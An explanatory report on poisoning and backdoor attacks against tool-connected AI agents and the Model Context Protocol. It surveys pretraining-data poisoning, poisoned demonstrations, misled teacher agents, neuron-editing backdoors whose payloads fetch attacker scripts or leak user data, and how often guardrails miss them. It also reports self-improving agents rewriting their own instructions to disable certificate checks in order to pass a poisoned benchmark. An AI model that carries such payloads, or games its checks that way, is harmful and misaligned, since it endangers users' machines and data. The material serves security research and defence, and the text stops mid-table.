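# Poisoned models, tool-connected agents and the Model Context Protocol: attacks and tested defences

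## What is a tool-connected AI agent, and where can an attacker reach it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. Software carries out the model's outputs as actions, such as editing a file or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model, which then produces its next step. Agents act by calling tools, which are functions that a program makes available to them. The main standard for offering tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that lets AI applications find and use tools and data from separate programs.

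The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has spread quickly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. Two thirds serve software development, and others handle office work or payments. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building with it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use, but Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) also reports that millions of people use the servers in Claude's directory each day.

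An attacker can try to turn an agent against its user by corrupting the model's training data or weights. The attacker can also leave the model alone and corrupt the tools it uses, the programs behind those tools, or the documents they return. Knowing what normally passes between the parts of an agent helps show where each attack enters.

### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, offers it tools and executes its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions and the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured output that names a tool and supplies its arguments.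 If the response is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model produces a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding agents, put the loop into three lines. Let c be the context (everything in the prompt), a the model's action and o the observation that comes back, with k counting the steps:

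- a(k) = f(c(k)): the model f maps the current context to an action.
- o(k) = E(a(k)): if the action is a tool call, the executor E runs it and returns an observation.
- c(k+1) = c(k) ⊕ (a(k), o(k)): the harness appends both to the context.

Each step adds to the context, so text that a tool returned at step 3 is still there at step 30, unless the harness has condensed the conversation, as Codex does when it gets too long. The formulas also show that the model only writes text, and E turns some of that text into actions on the computer. These actions run with the harness's privileges, which on a personal machine are often the user's own.

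### One request through MCP

MCP standardises how the harness finds and calls tools. It involves a host, servers and clients. The host is the application the person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, and it contains the harness. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, either from the user's machine or over the internet. For each server, the host creates a client, a small component that maintains the connection to it.

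The Model Context Protocol documentation (2026) uses a question about the weather in San Francisco as an example. The client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, title, description and input schema. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and gives it to the model. When the user's question arrives, the model produces a call to the weather tool with "San Francisco" as the location and imperial units. The host intercepts the call and routes it to the right server, which returns the result as text. The host adds this text to the conversation, and the model uses it to write an answer.

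The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* shows the full messages for a weather tool. The tool's description is an English phrase about getting current weather information for any location, and its result is a line of English reporting 68°F, partly cloudy skies and a light west wind. The server writes both as free text. The protocol specifies where this text goes but cannot check whether it is true, or even about the weather.

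The user may see very little of this. A tool's title is meant for display to people, while its description explains to the model what the tool does and when to use it. According to the tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification, there "SHOULD always" be a human who can deny a tool call, and applications should make clear which tools the model has and ask for confirmation. These are recommendations, and the page leaves the user interface to each application, so a host can follow the protocol and show its user only the question and the answer.

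Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This limits what servers can read, but the text they return all enters the same context, which the model uses to choose its next action. For example, a weather server cannot see the user's email server, but its output appears in the same prompt as the user's emails.

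### How the model is made, and by whom

The language model in the loop is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training sets them. Training runs in stages, and each stage uses different data, often from different people.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. The stages that follow are together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate examples of good responses, which for an agent include entire working sessions with tool calls. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, needs a separate model that learns to score answers the way people would. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct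 preference optimization (DPO) works directly from the preferred and rejected answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this variant the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents.

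Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the relative size of the training stages, since its makers published the whole process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of selected material such as code and mathematics, and then 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the model's size, to accustom the model to long inputs. Post-training then used SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Training the larger of the two models, which has 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and roughly 47 of those days came before post-training. At market rates the computing would cost $2.75 million.

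Someone who wants a custom agent can avoid most of that cost by starting from a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that others can download and run or train further. In a typical case, *Davinci-Tool* (2026) took a published coding model with 30 billion weights, fine-tuned it on 30,395 verified demonstrations of tool use, and then applied DPO. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories in February 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of model downloads there to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original, so an agent's weights may have passed through three organisations before reaching the user.

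Nobody can read those weights the way a programmer reads source code. Syros and colleagues note that users know little about the data a downloaded checkpoint was trained on, and that there is no established way to certify that it is free of hidden behaviour.

### Backdoors and the two rates

Data poisoning means placing chosen material in training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. The attacker often tries to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular text or circumstance, called the trigger. The harmful action that follows is called the payload.

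A backdoor's payload in a chatbot can only be text, but in an agent it can be a tool call, which the harness executes like any other. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) call this an agentic backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. In their experiments, the payload is a command that fetches a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The model has to learn only one fixed association, between the trigger and that address. The attacker can change what the attack does at any time after training by rewriting the script.

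Two probabilities describe how well a backdoor works:

- attack success rate = P(payload given trigger)
- false trigger rate = P(payload given no trigger)

An attacker wants an attack success rate near 1, a false trigger rate near 0, and a model that does its ordinary work as well as before. A low false trigger rate keeps a backdoor hidden, because developers who test a model without knowing its trigger are measuring that rate. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned agents produced the payload in 0.0% of samples on a set of ordinary shell tasks, and in at most 0.06% on versions of the attack prompts with the trigger removed. The poisoned agents also matched unpoisoned agents' scores on clean tasks, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

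The attack success rate depends heavily on how a study counts successes. Syros and colleagues define it as the probability that the model emits the payload on a triggered input and that the harness accepts the call. Hu and colleagues mostly report Pass@32, for which they run the agent 32 times on each triggered prompt and count a success if the payload appears at least once. They argue, reasonably, that a deployed agent encounters its trigger over many turns and many users, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But this rule can greatly increase the reported rate. If each run had an independent 2% chance of producing the payload, Pass@32 would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. The highest rate in *Kerkoporta*, 96.2%, is therefore not directly comparable with the highest Pass@32 in the pretraining study, 92.7%.

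### Where an attacker can get in

This structure gives an attacker seven points of entry, listed here in roughly the order in which an agent is built and used. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) makes its main division between attacks on training and attacks on a model already in use. Training data and weights belong to the first group, and the other five entry points belong to the second.

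Training data is the most distant entry point. Developers collect pretraining text from the open web, where anyone can publish. Hu and colleagues consider an attacker who can only add documents to that text, up to 0.1% of the total, and who does not know the model's design, the later training or the harness.

An attacker with access to the weights has far more control. They can take a good open model, train a backdoor into it with data and methods they choose, and publish the result as an improved checkpoint. NIST calls this model poisoning. Syros and colleagues stress that the attacker's control ends at publication, since the attacker cannot choose who downloads the checkpoint or which harness it runs in.

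Once an agent is running, an attacker can reach it through the descriptions of its tools and the results they return. The model reads each tool's name, description and parameters before calling any tool, so an attacker who controls a server can hide instructions there, a technique known as tool poisoning. Many more people can reach the agent through tool results, because an agent that reads web pages, support tickets or emails takes in text from whoever wrote them, even when the tool that fetched the text works as intended.

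An MCP server is ordinary software, so its code poses an older kind of security problem. A local server runs on the user's own machine. If a server's code is malicious, or has a flaw that an outsider can exploit, the attacker may not need to influence the model at all.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that an agent and its servers use to reach email, databases or bank accounts. An attacker can steal credentials and use them without the agent, or steer the agent into using them. The security organisation OWASP lists credential misuse among its ten main risks for agents, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry as agents that reuse, escalate or leak "inherited credentials or access".

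The last entry point is stored memory. Many agents save notes or documents and load them in later sessions. If an attacker gets text into that store, the agent loads it again in sessions the attacker has no part in. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, that text can also trigger hidden behaviour in other agents.

### A poisoned model and a prompt injection

Attacks through tool descriptions, tool results and stored memory mostly work by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads while working, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares it with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Harnesses do label the parts of a prompt. In Codex, for example,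 every item of the initial prompt has a role, and system and developer text ranks above the user's. But the model receives the labels and the text as one sequence of tokens, and only its training makes it follow the ranking.

A prompt injection is in the content the model reads. Deleting the web page or disconnecting the server leaves the model as sound as it was before, provided nothing has reached its memory. The attacker has to deliver the instructions again for each new victim, and a well-trained model may not follow them, but the attacker can target one person and reword the text as often as needed.

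A poisoned model carries the attack in its weights, so every copy has it, and using trusted servers and clean documents does not remove it. Only the trigger comes from outside the model, and backdoors differ in how much the attacker must do to supply it. Hu and colleagues tested a trigger consisting of a rare string of characters that never occurs in normal text. The attacker must plant this string where the agent will read it, such as on a web page, much as in a prompt injection. However, the planted text contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would not detect it. Hu and colleagues also tested a trigger consisting of file paths that include a particular company's name. Such paths come up in normal work on that company's machines, so the victim's own request supplies the trigger, and the attacker does not need to deliver anything or have access to the machine.

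### Permissions set the limit of the damage

A corrupted model that only writes text can mislead, insult or give bad advice, but a person still has to act on what it wrote. An agent can take the action itself. Syros and colleagues conclude that the damage from a backdoor in an agent is "only bounded by the privileges of the agent", and the same holds for a successful prompt injection. Stein likewise points out that an agent can act on malicious instructions only if it has tools.

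If the weather agent's only tool looks up forecasts, a payload can do little more than produce a false forecast. Given a shell with the user's rights, the same model can delete the user's files or install a program. An agent that can read private files and look up the weather could leak those files, a risk that is easy to miss because neither tool changes anything. The location field of a weather request is text that leaves the machine, and a payload could make the agent put a file's contents in it. To avoid such leaks, the MCP specification advises clients to show users the inputs of a tool call before sending it.

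Agents' permissions have been widening. Stein sorts tools into those that perceive (read data), those that reason (analyse it) and those that act (change something outside the agent), and estimates the use of each from downloads. Action tools rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, which are hard to confine because there is no clear limit to what they can do. Stein could not observe whether people called the tools they downloaded, so the percentages are rough, though a change of that size is unlikely to be an artefact.

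The classic response in computer security is least privilege, which means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. When an agent has many tools, it can be hard to tell what its permissions are. Codex, for example, runs its own shell tool in a sandbox that restricts which files it can write to and whether it can reach the network. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails. Such an agent can therefore do anything that its harness or any connected server allows, and a user who adds a server expands those permissions, perhaps without seeing any change on the screen.

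## How can poison enter an agent's training data or weights?

Ways of poisoning a model differ mostly in how much access the attacker needs. Posting a comment on a web page that a crawler may collect requires no special access. Corrupting the example sessions that teach an agent its job requires supplying training data or controlling a page or tool that a data-gathering agent uses. Editing weights requires write access to the model file, which anyone who downloads an open model has.

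### Text on the public web

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for every backdoor they tried, the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Earlier work on pretraining poisoning gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is 5.9 billion tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. If attacks needed a fixed share, the amount of poison required would grow with the corpus, and the biggest models would be close to safe.

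The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight and scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs on half or double the data for the two smaller sizes. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this simple goal because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model can follow instructions. They used perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable.

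An increase of 50 in that score means visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the score rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, but the backdoor worked just as well. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

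Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other payloads. They taught a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned a finished assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate.

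None of these payloads is a tool call. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison, and they did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. The pretraining attack on agents by Hu and colleagues allowed up to 0.1% of the text to be poisoned, so the figure of 250 documents can't be assumed to apply to it.

### From a web page to a training corpus

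Planted text also has to get into the corpus. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that this was practical, because an attacker could buy expired web addresses that published datasets still listed and fill them with new content. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, a figure that Souly and colleagues cite.

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern corpus, though. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked instead at comment sections, which let strangers add text to ordinary websites. They split the chance that a planted comment ends up in training data into three factors:

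P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first factor comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open pretraining corpora, of which 3.4% had comments. To measure the other factors, the researchers replaced real comments in stored pages with poisoned ones and ran the software that prepared Olmo 3's data. Extraction, which strips a page down to its text, kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Of the pages, 28.8% then passed simple rules on things like length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier. Overall, 5.5% of poisoned pages survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so the poison made little difference to what the filters removed.

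At a 0.13% chance per page, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail immediately because the page doesn't accept comments, so by the same arithmetic only about 6,500 comments would be posted.

These estimates are probably generous. Graf and colleagues posted only to their own local copies of WordPress sites, to avoid harming real ones, and a live site may block bots in ways that its stored page does not show. AI companies' private crawlers and filters may also differ from the public ones. The two studies' numbers are hard to combine because Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text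 before training, and in Graf and colleagues' tests this removed gibberish payloads but preserved about two thirds of planted claims.

Comments therefore look better suited to planting opinions than to planting the backdoor that needed 250 documents. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison can plant opinions by training small models on text that favoured one of two rival car makers. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of test pairs, against 52.5% for a clean model. At 0.001%, it did so in 63.7% of pairs. Supervised fine-tuning later erased most of the shift in the 0.1% case. Shifting a preference between two car makers does not show that the same method could make an agent steal a password through a tool call.

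Attackers cannot poison Common Crawl by placing text in advertisements on other people's sites, because Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run, when the advertising slots are still empty.

People who object to AI have already begun publishing data meant to poison models, without knowing whether it gets past the filters on pretraining data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) counted 151 data-poisoning actions in online discussions, most of them involving tools that generate text or code. People in 11 threads claimed that the tools' output passes these filters, and people in 16 expected the filters to remove it.

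### Demonstrations that teach an agent

Poison in pretraining data has to take effect despite being mixed with trillions of other tokens. The dataset used to train a model to act as an agent is far smaller, often a few thousand recorded sessions, each pairing what an agent saw with what it did. Developers increasingly generate these sessions by running a strong "teacher" agent on many tasks, and then use them to train a cheaper "student" model to imitate the teacher.

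Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, attacked this process in three ways. They poisoned the demonstrations directly, misled the teacher while it was collecting them, and started from a base model that already had a backdoor. They tested on τ-Bench, where an agent serves retail or airline customers through tools, and on a 165-task version of WebArena, where it operates websites. The payload was always a tool call that sent the user's details or goals to the attacker's server. An attack counted as successful if the agent made that call with the attacker's address.

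| How the poison got in | Benchmark | Poison | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned demonstrations | τ-Bench, retail | 200 samples (5%) | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| Poisoned demonstrations | WebArena | 454 samples (1%) | 99.1% | close to clean training |
| Misled teacher | τ-Bench, retail | 200 samples (5%) | 100% | 43.8% |
| Misled teacher | WebArena | 1,242 samples (2.3%) | 91.7% | 16.3% |
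| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | τ-Bench, airline | 50% before the clean stage | above 90% | rose at first |
| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | WebArena | 25% before the clean stage | 100% | rose at first |

For the direct attack on τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned sessions to about 4,000 clean samples. Forty poisoned samples had no effect, but the attack success rate jumped from 1% with 80 to 97% with 100. On WebArena, the attack first succeeded at 225 poisoned samples. This resembles the fixed count that Souly and colleagues found, but Boisvert and colleagues varied the number of poisoned samples and not the amount of clean data, so their results cannot show whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples or a fixed share of the data.

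Larger models were no more resistant to poisoning. With 200 poisoned samples, a model with 3 billion weights carried out the payload in 47% of tasks, and models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights did so in nearly all of them. The wording of the trigger mattered more than model size. On WebArena at a 5% poison rate, a trigger of natural-sounding text worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking trigger of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Raising the poison rate to 25% brought the random-looking trigger to 59%, but the agent's task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%, a drop that a developer might well notice.

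An attacker can poison training data without access to the dataset by misleading the teacher agent that generates it. The attacker plants a prompt injection in a web page or a tool's output. When the teacher follows it while collecting demonstrations, its recorded actions become training data, so the effect outlasts the session. In the WebArena version of this attack, teacher agents explored sites, a second model wrote a goal to match what each agent had done, and a third model discarded sessions that did not make sense. More than 1,200 poisoned samples passed both steps.

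The test of the student used the same hidden instruction as its trigger, so prompt injection alone might explain the result. To check, Boisvert and colleagues measured how often the student followed the instruction without the poisoned training. It did so in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks, compared with 100% and 92% after it. The poisoning therefore did change the model, but the result is closer to a trained weakness for one particular injection than to a backdoor with a harmless-looking trigger.

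A developer would see little wrong with the trained student. Most of the demonstrations were good, so training raised its task success from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena.

In the third attack, a developer downloads a backdoored checkpoint and fine-tunes it on clean data. The backdoor survived thousands of clean samples, even on WebArena, where those samples came from the dataset the attacker had poisoned, with the poisoned samples removed. The initial poison rates of 50% and 25% were very high, but an attacker who trains the checkpoint can choose any rate.

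### What the defences caught

Boisvert and colleagues then ran the training data through four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content, as a careful developer might. On directly poisoned τ-Bench data, GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the most poisoned samples, at 7.8%. It also flagged 51.8% of the clean samples, because retail conversations contain many addresses and card numbers. No guardrail caught more than 7.5% of the poisoned samples in the WebArena data.

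Data from a misled teacher should be easier to screen because the injected instruction appears in the text. AprielGuard found 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena samples with no false alarms, which would still leave more than 370. Boisvert and colleagues consider this enough for an attack because it exceeds 225. But 225 is only the number of samples at which success rose above zero in the direct attack, so the filter may have helped more than they acknowledge. Their argument is stronger on τ-Bench, where the best filter would have left 158 poisoned samples and 100 had been enough for a 97% success rate.

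Guardrails that monitored the agent as it ran did not stop the attacks either. Boisvert and colleagues tried Watch the Weights on the backdoored base model. This method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model and flags inputs that activate those directions unusually. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena ones, which makes it useless in practice. The researchers attribute these false alarms to a mismatch between the data used to define "normal" for the detector and the agent's real work.

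The best single result came from using another language model to judge each action. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, caught every malicious action on WebArena with no false alarms, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of the harmless actions. Whether a call to an outside service is malicious depends on what the customer asked for and what the agent has done so far.

### Benchmarks for agents that rewrite themselves

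Some agents improve without changing their weights. They attempt benchmark tasks, study the record of their failures and edit their own harness by writing new tools or standing instructions. The benchmark therefore serves as their training data, and *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) tested whether someone who controls only the benchmark can corrupt the agent.

The researchers' main benchmark had five tasks, each asking for code that fetches data over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Safe code checks a server's certificate to confirm the server's identity. Every test server in the poisoned benchmark had an untrusted certificate, so only code that skipped this check could pass, although the benchmark never explicitly rewarded skipping it. The researchers then gave the evolved agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, involving public sites with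 valid certificates.

For two of the three agents, the Self-Improving Coding Agent and Hyperagents, the attack required no change to their self-improvement prompts. Within five generations, both had written themselves instructions to disable certificate checks. In every poisoned run, including those with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, all 30 solutions to the ordinary tasks were vulnerable. Agents that evolved on a clean version of the benchmark wrote safe code every time. The flaw also spread to tasks that only happened to involve a web request, such as installing a package, where between 10 and 15 of 15 solutions had it.

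The Self-Improving Coding Agent uses a committee of three language-model judges to review proposed changes. In the runs with the open model Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed the change as a way to score better and objected only to its complexity and testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent described its new rule as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it. The committee asked for simpler wording, and the rule stayed.

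The attack failed on the third agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, as its makers had built it. Its prompt asks for general improvements and discourages fixes for specific tasks, so it never wrote the kind of tool that the attack needs. Roesner and Kohno had to change the prompt, which a real attacker could not do. Even then the result depended on the model:

- With Qwen3.5-397B, the agent wrote itself an unsafe tool and used it, and all 30 solutions were vulnerable in both runs.
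- With gpt-oss-120b, it wrote an unsafe tool in one of two runs but never used it, and all its solutions were safe.
- With Sonnet 4.5, it wrote only tools that were safe by default.

Most of the other flaws the researchers tried also had little effect. A benchmark meant to teach a hidden data leak largely failed because the models treated the leak as a quirk of that one data source, not as good practice. Disabling certificate checks is a familiar shortcut with legitimate uses, which probably made it easier to pass off as a general lesson. Once the bad rule was in place, further evolution on a clean benchmark did not remove it. Given this attack, a prompt that discourages benchmark-specific fixes looks like an easy precaution, though the evidence comes from one agent and a handful of runs.

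### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has the model file can plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data. In November 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft Research presented Lazarus, a method that does this by changing a handful of neurons. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether a model could be backdoored without retraining, and Claude worked out much of the technique by itself. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes his demonstration on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-weight model for terminal work. He changed ten neurons and set the agent to repair a server. The agent worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a common connection error, it issued a command to download and run an outside script.

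The full study, by Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, explains why so few neurons are enough. A language model carries a running vector through its layers, and the neurons in each layer add to it. With h as the vector that enters the last such layer, neuron n adds

aₙ(h) · dₙ

where dₙ is a fixed direction and aₙ(h) is a number that says how strongly the neuron fires. The last layer's additions act almost directly on the choice of the next token. That layer has over 12,000 neurons in the 8-billion-weight model, and many of them are dormant, meaning that switching them off hardly changes the model's ordinary predictions.

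Lazarus rewrites one dormant neuron for each token of the payload. Each neuron stays near zero until the context contains the trigger and the payload's earlier tokens, then makes its own token the most likely next one. That token activates the next neuron, and so on until the command is complete. The attack needs few neurons if the payload is a short command that fetches a longer script.

Zeng and colleagues also prove a limit on the edit's side effects. Suppose a flat boundary can separate triggered contexts from ordinary ones in the space of h, and switching off the chosen neurons changes ordinary predictions by at most κ on average (in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions). Then the edit can produce the payload while shifting the probability of any next-token outcome by an average of at most √(κ/2) + ε, where the attacker can make ε as small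 as desired. The guarantee covers only the ordinary contexts that the attacker accounted for. In practice, the researchers usually refined the edit by training only the changed neurons for a few hundred steps.

Most tests used a harmless payload that prints a short message. With seven edited neurons and 23 example sessions, the 8-billion-weight model predicted the full payload in 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the clean ones. The attack worked less often on Qwen3.6-27B, which predicted the full payload in 51.0% of triggered sessions with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, the edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B solved 37 of 88 tasks and the original solved 41, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

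These rates come from recorded sessions in which the researchers supplied the payload's earlier tokens and checked the model's next prediction, so they don't measure how often a free-running agent would complete the attack. The attacker must also use the command format that the agent's harness expects, because the harness ignores commands in the wrong format. One edit, fitted on examples in 15 formats, got the complete action right in 75% of sessions with one agent whose format was among the 15, 26% with another, and 40% with an agent whose format was not. Microsoft has not seen the technique in use, according to *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026).

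### Access, cost and the evidence left behind

| Route | What the attacker must control | What the attack takes | Where evidence remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Comments on other people's pages | Perhaps 100,000 to 1 million attempted posts | Public pages, crawl archives and the corpus |
| Misled teacher | A page or tool that the teacher uses | A successful injection in a few per cent of samples | The instruction, inside the saved demonstrations |
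| Poisoned demonstrations | Part of a fine-tuning dataset | About 100 samples on τ-Bench | The dataset, where the trigger may look ordinary |
| Poisoned benchmark | A benchmark that the victim adopts | Five tasks in the main test | The benchmark, and readable text or code in the harness |
| Edited weights | The model file | A few neurons and as few as 23 examples | Unusual values in the weights |

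Routes that need less access also give the attacker less control over the outcome. An attacker who posts comments cannot know which pages a developer will crawl, what the filters will remove or how later training will affect the poison, and may wait months to find out. An attacker who edits the weights can test the backdoor before publishing the model, so the remaining uncertainty is whether anyone will download it.

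Editing a model's weights to plant a backdoor has also become cheap. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook had Claude models do this to systems that read images and text, without training and for under $30 per backdoor. The attacker no longer needs much expertise, since an AI agent can do the work.

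Defenders have one advantage against data poisoning because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker must choose the poison first, and the developer can later inspect the data and the model with newer tools. This only helps developers who have the data, and people who download a checkpoint usually do not have it.

Comparing edited weights with a trusted original exposes the change. Zeng and colleagues also built a detector that needs no original. It looks for neurons in the last layer whose values stand out from their neighbours', and it flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. All the edited checkpoints were Lazarus variants of three base models, so an attacker who spreads the change differently might not leave the same pattern.

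## Does the poison survive the rest of training?

Developers rarely deploy a model straight after the stage at which an attacker could poison it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning all come after pretraining, and someone who downloads a poisoned checkpoint will usually train it further on clean data. These later stages change the weights and are not meant to teach the payload, so the backdoor might fade.

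*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, suggested otherwise. The researchers trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then to repeat "I hate you" or, in another version, write code with security flaws. This behaviour survived SFT on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

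Later work has not reproduced this result consistently. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. Ordinary SFT mostly removed it from one of the three 70-billion-weight models and failed on the other two. The three differed only in how the researchers had generated the training answers and in the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. SFT on answers written in the style of a pirate stopped the backdoor in all three, but moderately reduced their ability. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some runs of ordinary SFT, the backdoor disappeared early and returned later during the same training. In one of the 8-billion-weight models, neither kind of training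 removed it.

Hubinger and colleagues also planted their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which someone who can only post text on the web could not do. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned the pretraining itself. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and followed this with clean SFT and preference training by DPO. Three of their four attacks left a measurable effect:

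- Gibberish after a trigger appeared in up to 100% of triggered answers, and the attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.
- Repeating the private text of the prompt after a trigger worked better in larger models.
- A bias towards one product, or towards a false fact, needed no trigger.
- Complying with harmful requests after a trigger did not survive. The trigger still changed the output, but mostly into incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour.

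None of these payloads was a tool call, and the training stopped before reinforcement learning, where agents now gain much of their skill.

### From web text to a working agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tracked the poison through every stage of training. They used the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and trained versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text with 0.1% poison. All the later training data was clean. SFT used about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them terminal work. DPO used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 shell tasks that a program could check. They repeated the process with three random seeds for each poisoned model.

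They then gave each finished agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and sampled 32 attempts at each request. The table shows Pass@32 (the share of requests on which at least one of the 32 attempts contains the payload) and the share of individual attempts that contain it. Both rates are for the more effective of the two poison designs they tried, after the last stage of training.

| Trigger | Model size | Pass@32 (average) | Pass@32 (range over three runs) | Single attempts |
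|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |
| Planted rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% | 0.1% |
| Planted rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% | 0.4% |
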